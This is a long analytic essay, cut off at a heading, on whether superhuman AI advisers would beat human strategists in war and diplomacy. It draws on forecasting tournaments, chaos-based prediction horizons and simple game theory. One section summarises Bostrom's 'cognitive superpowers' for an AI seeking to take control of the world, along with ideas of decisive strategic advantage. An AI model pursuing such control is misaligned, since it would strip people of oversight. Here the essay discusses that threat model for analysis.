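# Would superhuman AI advisers outperform human strategists in war and statecraft?

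## The claim, its critics and the terms of the dispute

Governments take advice on war and diplomacy from ministers, general staffs, ambassadors and intelligence officers, and artificial intelligence may come to supply some of it. Here, an AI adviser is a system that recommends courses of action to a human leader, who decides. A superhuman adviser is one that reasons far better than the best human strategists, and not only faster. People disagree sharply about how much better a state with such an adviser would do in war and statecraft than a state that relies on able people. A further question is where any gain would come from.

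Armed forces already use AI in their headquarters. In August 2026, NATO announced that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability (M.L.R. Smith, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Headquarters staff use Maven to follow the situation and speed up decisions, and about 550 people worked with it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. How good such systems are today is a separate question from how much any advice, however good, could change. A bad campaign plan from a 2026 model is weak evidence about what a much better planner could do. And if chance or geography decides a war, better models will not change that.

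### Levels of war, and advising as against deciding

Soldiers divide the conduct of war into three levels. Strategy is matching means to political ends, operations is arranging campaigns, and tactics is fighting single engagements. The Allied decision to defeat Germany before Japan, and to invade France to do it, was strategic. Choosing Normandy over the Pas-de-Calais and setting the order in which troops and supplies went ashore were operational decisions. A company working its way up the bluffs behind Omaha Beach was fighting at the tactical level. Skill at one level does not guarantee success at the next, so an army can win most of its engagements and still lose the war.

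Smith, in the same Military Strategy Magazine essay, defines strategy as a calculation about ends and means in pursuit of political objectives, made under interaction and uncertainty. Interaction means that the other side responds to every move, and uncertainty means that the strategist has to make the calculation without knowing some of the facts it depends on.

Advising also differs from deciding. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman illustrate the difference by imagining two companies. In the first, the leaders ask an AI to simulate the effects of a decision and perhaps to suggest one. The AI has to explain how its suggestion would improve a measure they understand, such as market share, and the leaders make the choice. In the second, the AI is chief executive. It picks a long-term strategy that may have no short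 explanation, much as the only full justification for a queen sacrifice in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. The owners have to follow the strategy blindly or forgo its benefit.

States could drift from taking AI advice to letting AI decide, even if leaders still formally approve every recommendation. Michael Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, thinks leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the outcome, ever to hand over strategic decisions completely. But Mazarr also cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people facing tiring and uncertain problems accept a model's answer instead of judging for themselves.

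### The strong claim

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary of one chapter, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought most useful to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing here means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an adviser could be a better strategist than every living general and still fall well short of that standard.

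Bostrom also popularized the term decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the period and the rivals. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter test. The holder must be able, acting alone, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do it. Pimpale includes political will because a government gains no advantage from an option it would never take. His nearest precedent is the early Cold War, when the United States had usable atomic weapons and the Soviet Union did not. Some American hawks, including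 senior officers, urged a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

Bostrom was writing about an AI that acts for itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has applied similar reasoning to an AI that serves a state. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The geniuses are millions of copies of an AI system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei then listed four ways a government might use such a system to gain or keep power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic decision-making, for which he coined the phrase "virtual Bismarck".

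Otto von Bismarck was the Prussian statesman who unified Germany through three short wars between 1864 and 1871, each against an opponent whom Prussian diplomacy had left without effective allies. For nearly all that time, he was a minister whom the king could overrule. Calling an AI a virtual Bismarck suggests skill in choosing which wars to fight and when to stop, more than skill on the battlefield. Amodei expects such an AI to make the best use of the weapons, the surveillance and the propaganda, and probably to find strategies no one has thought of. He expects it to make diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic strategy substantially more effective.

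In the comparison that people remember, a little earlier in the essay, Amodei considers a case where one country's military controls the whole population of geniuses and other countries have nothing equivalent. In that case, he writes, the other countries would be "outsmarted at every turn", much as mice would be in a war against humans. He also says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood, and on nuclear weapons he says only that he doubts deterrence would be sure to hold.

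The language was firmer by June 2026, when Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power". He suggested that a state with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence work. If it fought a state without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, the result could resemble Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar comparison, to the Conquistadors and the Aztecs, but distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, whereas a "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance.

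These images conflate the benefits of better tools and information with the benefits of better strategy. Marines would beat swordsmen because they have rifles, and a brilliant swordsman on the general's staff would not help much. Amodei himself has most of the geniuses designing things, building things or collecting information, and only a tenth working on strategy. A state might therefore gain enormously from the tools and information AI produces but little from its advice, or the other way round. The case for the virtual Bismarck must rest on what a state could achieve by making better choices with its existing forces and allies, and with any new means those choices produce in time to matter.

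Bostrom observed that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied, in an objection quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but have never ruled over them, and Davis asked what would follow if a supercomputer stood to a person as an elephant stands to a mouse.

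### The critics

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far surpass people in many fields. But they think extra intelligence would improve long-range plans only a little, because the world soon becomes unpredictable to everyone.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also assumes that the technology arrives, and examines the obstacles it would face. Weisiger argues that capable opponents try to be unpredictable, and that modern firepower inflicts heavy losses on anyone trying to break a well-prepared defence, however clever the attacker is.

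Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, concedes the least. Lindsay puts the chance of an AI that exceeds people in every cognitive task at close to zero, a forecast that looks bolder now than it did then. The more durable part of the argument is that machines predict while people judge, which means deciding which outcomes are worth pursuing and what to give up for them. One can accept that judgement stays with people without sharing the forecast.

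Some people inside the AI companies also treat the question as open. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) list the main technical uncertainties, including what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating tactics, which they link to the possibility of decisive advantage. None of the senior national security figures they interviewed for the paper expressed confidence in predicting how things would go.

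### Headroom and returns to intelligence

Two terms help clarify the disagreement. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Returns to intelligence measure how much an outcome improves when only the reasoning behind it improves.

A child who knows the few correct replies in noughts and crosses never loses. Even a computer that has worked through all 255,168 possible games can only draw with that child, so being more intelligent than a bright eight-year-old gives no further advantage against such an opponent. But the computer will often beat a child who forgets to block, so the return on skill depends partly on how many mistakes the opponent makes.

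In chess, by contrast, the best human players were far below the ceiling, and they now cannot seriously compete with software on an ordinary laptop. The dispute about war is partly over which of these games war resembles more, and at which level. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion, suspects that intelligence in general has an upper bound. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, so further increases matter little past a certain point. He grants that even clever people have not reached that point.

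A task can leave plenty of room for better thinking and still gain little from it, because something else is in short supply. Amodei made this point in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces the passage. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots do little good once the planes run out. If it has 100 planes and 80 pilots, and each sortie takes one of each, twenty more pilots allow twenty more sorties at a time, but the next twenty allow none. Amodei proposed asking which other factors become the limit once intelligence is abundant.

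The condition that "all else stays fixed" limits the definition to gains from using existing resources better. An adviser that finds a better use for the 100 planes therefore shows a return to intelligence in the strict sense. Finding a way to build planes faster relaxes the limit itself, which may be far more valuable, but the gain comes only once the factories deliver the additional planes.

The returns to greater intelligence also don't have to be smooth. Pruet and colleagues describe planning depth, the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably work out consequences under realistic limits of time and information. Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until a planner follows their consequences far enough. If a trap closes at the sixth decision, a planner that sees four decisions ahead will walk into it. Improving that planner to five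 decisions changes nothing, but improving it to six lets it see the trap. A side that sees past the trap can also set it for an opponent who does not. Extra intelligence could therefore help very little for a while and then help a lot at once. Pruet and colleagues offer this as a possibility to investigate, and how many real operations work this way is an empirical question.

### Three comparisons

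Claims about superhuman advisers often don't specify whom the adviser is supposed to outperform. There are three possibilities, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

The simplest comparison is between AI and people working without AI help. Most game results are of this kind, and so is any test in which a model and a group of officers each write a plan for an examiner to mark. Such comparisons measure how good the AI is, but few governments in a future war would be working without AI help.

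A human team with its own AI tools would be a harder rival. Barak and Edelman think this is the comparison that matters, and imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against one run entirely by AI. In chess, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments of that sort since AlphaZero and the jump in engine strength that followed, presumably, as Barak and Edelman say, because the person no longer adds anything. They do not expect the same to happen with running a company or a country.

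The dispute also covers one state's AI against another's. In Amodei's example of the mice, only one side has powerful AI. Critics object that defenders would find countermeasures, but Amodei answers that they would need comparably powerful AI to do so, and that the outcome therefore depends on the balance between the two sides' systems. Mazarr imagines both sides having such systems, with AI models playing out national strategies mostly against other models and trading dozens of moves a day. If the two advisers are equally good, much of what each one adds may cancel out, even though both are far better than any person and neither government would dare to switch its own off. The advantage depends on the size of the gap between the systems and on the quality of the opposing army. Weisiger expects an AI-equipped military to pull further ahead of unprepared opponents, but to gain less against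 an advanced force that lacks the same AI.

### From better thinking to a better outcome

Suppose that an adviser does reason far better than anyone alive. For a war or a negotiation to end differently as a result, the advantage has to survive a series of steps:

- The adviser has to foresee what each option would lead to.
- It has to outwit an opponent who adapts.
- It has to turn the idea into a plan that a staff can carry out.
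- The leader has to be persuaded, and may have good reasons for doubt.
- Troops have to make the plan work with the forces they have.
- Industry and transport have to keep them supplied.
- Threats have to move a rival government, perhaps a nuclear-armed one, whose resolve (the cost and risk it will bear rather than give way) may be greater than it looks.
- Someone has to turn military success into a settlement that lasts.

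An example with invented numbers shows why people can draw opposite conclusions from this list. Suppose success requires all eight steps, and each has an independent 80% chance of going well. The overall chance of success is then about 17%. An adviser that makes one step certain raises it only to 21%, while one that lifts every step to 95% raises it to 66%. The idea of a virtual Bismarck assumes improvement at nearly every step, whereas the critics each name steps that they think would hardly improve. Real cases don't fit the example's assumptions neatly, since a state may get its way by threats without fighting, and a shortage of shells changes which plans are worth making. The opponent will also be trying to lower every one of these probabilities.

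## How far ahead a better mind can see

To recommend a course of action, an adviser has to know roughly what it would lead to, and in politics very small events can change the outcome. On the evening of 9 November 1989, Günter Schabowski, a member of East Germany's ruling Politburo, read out new rules for travel to the West at a press conference. He didn't know that the government intended them to start the next day, with people applying for visas in an orderly way. When reporters asked when the rules took effect, he said that, as far as he knew, it was immediately. Television news reported that the border was open, crowds went to the crossings, and before midnight outnumbered guards without clear orders let them through the Berlin Wall.

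In autumn 1989, a good analyst could have known that East Germany was deep in debt and that its citizens were leaving in large numbers through neighbouring countries. The date and manner of the Berlin Wall's opening were much harder to foresee, because they depended on how viewers reacted to broadcasters and how guards reacted to the crowd. Suppose a forecaster misjudges one person, whose conduct changes what two others do, and each of them affects two more. After ten rounds, the forecast is wrong about more than a thousand people. Most slips people make don't spread like this, because someone corrects them or nobody notices, but it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will.

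### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline, such as a guess that next year will resemble this one. A model from the study of chaotic systems gives a rough idea of what sets it. Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present contains an error δ, and the error grows in proportion to its own size at a rate λ. After a time t, it has grown to δe^(λt). Call the largest tolerable error a. The horizon T is the moment when the error reaches a, so δe^(λT) = a. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives:

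T = (1/λ) ln(a/δ)

If the error in an estimate doubles every month, its growth rate λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month. Suppose a general staff knows an enemy's strength to within 1%, and its plans stop working once the estimate is off by 32%. Going from 1% to 32% takes five doublings, so the staff can see five months ahead. An adviser with a thousand times better knowledge of the present would extend that horizon by ln(1000)/ln 2, or about ten months, to fifteen. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about ten more. Halving the growth rate would double the horizon, but that rate depends mostly on the world and little on the observer.

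So far, the forecaster understands perfectly how the present turns into the future. Nobody understands politics like that. If faulty understanding adds a fresh error ε each month, the horizon becomes:

T = (1/λ) ln[(a + ε/λ)/(δ + ε/λ)]

With ε at one percentage point a month, the general staff's horizon shrinks from five months to 3.8. Improving its information a thousandfold now adds less than a month, because its faulty understanding still spoils the forecast. If both errors shrink a thousandfold, the staff regains the ten extra months. Spies and satellites reduce δ, while better reasoning mainly reduces ε. An adviser that understood how governments behave might therefore add a good deal that more intelligence-gathering could not.

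The formula is a simplification, since errors in political forecasts don't all grow at the same rate. A government can estimate its pool of 18-year-old conscripts nearly eighteen years ahead, while a coalition cabinet can fall in an afternoon. The formula can also overstate how much better measurements extend a forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, so each finer set of measurements gains less time than the last. If the first refinement gains five days and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed ten days.

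Barak and Edelman make a similar argument without the formula. They expect forecasting error to rise with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. Sophisticated methods beat simple ones by a wide margin at short horizons, but the margin eventually disappears. They give the example of weather forecasting, where heavy computation improves predictions days to weeks ahead. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work in the "Goldilocks zone" between questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can. In Barak and Edelman's view, an AI's advantage will be large in that zone, and long-term strategy lies mostly beyond it. They add, as a separate difficulty, that AI is hard to train on distant rewards.

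Their curve of error against time is a sketch with no dates on it, so it doesn't show how much further ahead a better mind could see. Ten extra months of foresight would add little to a rivalry that lasts forty years, but could matter much more in a campaign like the fall of France in 1940, which took six weeks.

An adviser can also help without forecasting a whole war. It can look a month ahead, recommend something, see what happens and look again. Each new forecast starts from current information, so errors have less time to grow. A machine that can redo the whole plan overnight has an advantage over a staff that needs weeks. Frequent revision works as long as the leader can change course within the period the adviser can forecast. It works badly for choices that are slow to take effect or hard to undo, such as ordering a class of submarines, joining an alliance or crossing a border. Current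 models also have trouble revising their forecasts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a study called EvolveCast, in which language models typically changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived.

### What Swedish conscripts can tell us

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from careers. For decades, the Swedish army tested nearly every young man's cognitive ability at about 18, on a scale from 1 to 9 with an average near 5 and a standard deviation near 2. Barak and Edelman took average scores by occupation from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) and picked out the jobs they judged to involve decisions over the longest horizons.

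| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

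Mayors, members of parliament and heads of large companies average less than one standard deviation above the mean on cognitive tests, and doctors score higher than all three groups. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The army's test could not have put any group that high, because its top score covers the best 4% of men, but the main point still holds. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same army records for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five were in the top 5%.

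These averages may not be evidence about horizons, because they reflect who gets a job rather than how much intelligence helps in doing it. Medical schools admit people largely on grades and tests, which reward the kind of ability the army measured, while voters and company boards don't require such tests. Within politics, however, Dal Bó and colleagues found that scores rise from failed council candidates to elected councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size. If senior people look further ahead than junior ones, as Barak and Edelman's reading requires, then longer horizons go with higher scores within both professions.

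Leaders also need more than one ability. The army's psychologists interviewed each man to assess traits such as initiative and emotional stability, and Adams and colleagues estimated how much each measure counted towards becoming a chief executive. The interview got a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height therefore counted nearly as much as an extra IQ point, though few people think height improves foresight. Few men are good on all three measures, even if they are outstanding on none, and the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% on the combination.

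Adams and colleagues' result on firm performance supports Barak and Edelman most. Among chief executives who had moved between firms, the three traits explained even less about how the firms performed than about the executives' own pay. Firm performance is closer than pay to a measure of the returns to intelligence, and those returns look small. But the data cover only fairly clever to very clever Swedish men, and within that range pay rose with the traits in nearly a straight line, with no obvious levelling off at the top. An adviser far outside the human range might do much better or hardly better at all, and these records can't show which.

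### Experts and superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments measure foresight more directly. Tim Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would come next, and wondered what it meant to call them experts. Over roughly two decades, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically had to predict whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease.

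Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that, on average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers equal chances, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who saw everything through one big theory, but the best statistical models beat them too. For events about five years away, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance.

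American intelligence agencies funded a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which teams competed to find the best ways of drawing out and combining probability judgements (*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, 2026). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, most of them about events in the coming year. The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions. About an hour's training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and people working in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. After each year, the project grouped the most accurate 2% together and called them superforecasters.

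Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away, according to *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. They had no secret information, and reducing δ alone would be a hard way to triple the horizon. Tripling T in the formula means cubing the ratio a/δ, which in the general staff's case would rise from 32 to more than 32,000. More likely, the superforecasters made fewer reasoning mistakes. They scored higher than about 80% of the population on intelligence tests, but a readiness to revise their beliefs and improve their methods predicted success about three times as strongly as intelligence did.

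This shows that ordinary human forecasts had a lot of room for improvement, so an AI adviser might do better. A state could also get much of that improvement by hiring better human forecasters.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on future events. The main measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

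The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, then the best model tested, scored 0.101. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026. In July, ahead of that projection, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events.

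Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, was unimpressed. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and did little updating, although teamwork and updating are what make superforecasters good. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the two-year gap, but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it may have been copying them. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, while Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently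 beaten it.

In the summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The professionals still did better as individuals in summer 2026, when four of the ten finished ahead of every bot.

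Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, and in 2026 one won a seasonal cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he wrote that AIs could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close, mainly because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

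By late 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people on questions that resolve soon enough to score. A system needs only about ten days of results to appear on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking and fifty for the main one, and Good Judgment describes Metaculus's tournament questions as short-term by definition. Nobody can score a 2026 system's five-year forecasts until 2031.

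The rankings also don't show how much room there is to improve on the best human forecasters. A pseudonymous analyst's post, *The Copier Line* (2026), compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices supplied with the questions. Of 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 scored worse than those prices, and none reliably beat them after the analyst corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The prices may already contain most of what anyone could know about such questions, or perhaps no person or machine is good enough yet to beat them.

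Some people selling AI forecasts say they are beating the markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder who claimed that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Founders whose systems lost everything had less reason to tell him. But the claimed gain is more plausible than it looks, because a small edge compounds over many bets. A forecaster who wins 55% of even-money bets, staking a tenth of the money each time, would typically need about 2,200 bets to grow it that much.

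The same could apply to a state that makes enough decisions. An adviser that is right 55% of the time is almost certain to be right on most of 1,000 separate decisions of equal weight, but has only a 61% chance of being right on most of seven. States run thousands of convoys, patrols and customs inspections, but leaders decide whether to go to war only a few times in a career, and one bad decision can ruin them before the adviser's small edge adds up.

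### Forecasting wars and rival powers

Short-term questions about elections and interest rates differ considerably from the questions a war leader needs answered. Researchers who forecast armed conflict have found it hard to improve on a very simple baseline, a place's own recent history. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2022), by Samuel Bazzi, Christopher Blattman and colleagues, used unusually good data from Colombia and Indonesia, covering two decades of local violence and hundreds of other variables. Its machine-learning models, predicting one year ahead, reliably identified the places where violence persisted but were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, used topics drawn from millions of newspaper articles to predict new outbreaks. News coverage gives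 some warning in countries without recent fighting, but outbreaks there are so rare that even a useful model raises many false alarms.

A minister can already guess that a violent province will probably stay violent. The valuable forecasts are about turning points, where past violence is the least useful guide. Models that forecast conflict from statistics and news are also much narrower than a superhuman adviser would be, because they can't read a general's private messages or reason about the general's motives.

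A strategy game allows a cleaner test because researchers can replay it many times from the same position. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used FreeCiv, a game in which civilisations explore, trade and fight. The researchers ran eight games, each with five computer-controlled powers, and saved them at turn 60. They then continued each game from that point 1,000 times, with different random numbers, up to turn 210. If a city fell in 300 of those replays, its true chance of falling was 30%. The researchers gave 24 language models a written report of the position at turn 60 and compared the models' forecasts with the true chances. This comparison removes the error due to luck and leaves only the forecaster's, so it is a rare direct measure of how much forecasts could improve.

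On events with a true chance between 5% and 95%, none of the 24 models beat a baseline that simply used how often similar events happened in the other games. The baseline missed by about 27 percentage points (the square root of its average squared error), and the best model missed by about 32. More capable models scored only slightly better than weaker ones. When the models predicted quantities, their error more than doubled between turn 90 and turn 210, much as Barak and Edelman would expect.

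Some of that error was avoidable, though. At the longest range, 56% of outcomes exceeded levels that the models had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. The models kept underestimating how much the powers would grow, a bias that a better forecaster could remove. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, and gave them only a partial report, whereas the baseline drew on how other games had turned out. In a city-building simulation, most of the models beat the baseline. The test therefore reflects badly on low-effort forecasts by 2026 models, but it is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts could become. Even the baseline missed by 27 points, which leaves a lot of error to reduce, although nobody could eliminate all of it from the report alone.

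The same study also ran a test closer to giving advice. After the models made a first forecast, the researchers told them one true fact about what happened next and asked them to forecast again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first.

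An adviser has to answer conditional questions constantly, since every recommendation rests on a claim about what would happen if the leader took it. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Questions about causes are harder still. A government that imposes a blockade may be more likely to be at war a year later, but perhaps only because governments impose blockades when war is already close. A leader needs to know what the blockade itself would change. One approach is to forecast every combination of the other relevant facts and compare the cases that differ only in the blockade. Ten yes-or-no facts make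 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, though an AI could forecast them all if someone paid for the extra computing.

An adviser that can work through so many cases could help even if it can't tell which one will come true, because a leader can prepare for several. For example, a general might have one reserve corps and face an enemy who could attack in the north or the south. A corps stationed in either place always stops an attack there but never stops one in the other. A corps at a railway junction between them arrives late but stops either attack 80% of the time. If the forecast gives the north a 60% chance, the junction is the better choice. It is still better if a more capable adviser can justifiably raise that forecast to 75%. Better foresight changes where the corps should go only when the forecast for one side exceeds 80%. At 90%, sending the corps there raises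 the chance of stopping the attack by ten percentage points. A good hedge therefore makes a state safer but reduces the value of better forecasts, and the enemy's general can hedge too.

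## What superior play wins against an opponent who adapts

An enemy who guesses an attacker's plan will move to counter it, whereas forecasting a storm doesn't change its course. Game theory, the mathematics of contests between sides that react to each other, makes it possible to work out how much good play can win against an opponent who adapts.

### Two routes and one guard

Suppose an attacker can advance by route A or route B, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one of them. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The attack's chance of success depends on both:

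| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 20% | 80% |
| Attack on B | 60% | 40% |

If the attacker always takes route A, the defender will learn to guard it, and only 20% of attacks will succeed. Always taking B raises that to 40%. The attacker can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities so that the defender cannot predict the route. Let p be the probability of taking A. Against a defender who guards A, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 − 0.4p. Against a defender who guards B, it succeeds with probability 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.4p. These are equal when p is 0.25, so an attacker who takes A with that probability has a 50% chance of success whichever route the defender guards.

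The defender can likewise hold attacks on either route to a 50% chance of success by guarding each route half the time. That makes 50% the value of this game, the result each side can guarantee itself by playing perfectly. No adviser, however intelligent, can improve the attacker's chances against a defender who decides by secretly tossing a fair coin, because no adviser can predict the toss.

Suppose the defender guards B 70% of the time, and the attacker knows it. An attack on A will meet a guard only 30% of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80%, or 62%. The extra twelve percentage points come from the defender's mistake, which an adviser who is good at reading opponents could find. To gain them, the attacker has to abandon the safe mixture, because attacking A one time in four would still win only half the time against this defender. But if the attacker always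 chooses A, the defender may notice the pattern.

The attacker can also get past 50% by changing the game. If a spy reports where the guards are before every attack, the attacker can always take the open route and will beat the coin-tossing defender 70% of the time. The defender's best response is to guard A permanently, which still lets the attacker win 60% of the time. A much larger army would also raise the attacker's win rate. Better reasoning with the same information and troops can't produce these gains.

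### The best gamble is still a gamble

Weisiger applies this logic to war, arguing that armies in fierce competition learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time and suffer losses when it won. His main example is the German conquest of France in May 1940. The Allies expected the main attack to come through the Low Countries and sent many of their best mobile troops into Belgium to meet it. Germany sent most of its armoured divisions through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills further south, and they reached the Channel ten days after the offensive began. If the French and British generals had understood sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger writes that an AI might have identified the best possible gamble, but the attack could still have failed.

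That seems right, but it leaves open how much better the best gamble is than the one a human staff would have chosen. Germany's earlier plans put the main effort in Belgium, where it would have run into the strongest Allied armies. If, to use invented numbers, such a plan had a 20% chance of knocking France out of the war and the Ardennes plan had a 50% chance, a government that switched would still fail half the time, but the advice to switch would have been very valuable. The campaign happened only once, so nobody knows the true odds. However, German officers found the better plan without a machine.

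The two-route game also favours the defender by assuming that he can choose a route by tossing a coin. Real commanders have doctrines and favourite plans, and they answer to politicians who would not forgive them for leaving a city open because of a coin toss. The Allied move into Belgium, for example, followed a plan that the generals had settled months earlier. An adviser might detect such habits in training exercises, speeches and intercepted messages. Counting past choices would help it little, because few generals fight ten campaigns, and even a defender who tosses a fair coin has about a 17% chance of guarding B at least seven times out of ten.

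In the game, both sides also know every option. Suppose there is a third route, C, across a marsh that everyone believes is impassable. An attack there succeeds 90% of the time if the route is unguarded and 10% if it is guarded. The first attacker to think of it has a 90% chance of success, forty percentage points higher than without it. After that, the defender has to cover three routes with one force. The best mixture (guarding A 39% of the time, B 18% and C 42%) limits the chance of success on any route to about 56%, which reduces the attacker's gain from the discovery to six points.

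It is hard to tell from a handful of wars whether human strategists are that predictable and miss such routes. Games give better evidence, because experts have studied some of them for decades and machines have since shown what those experts overlooked.

### Poker and Stratego

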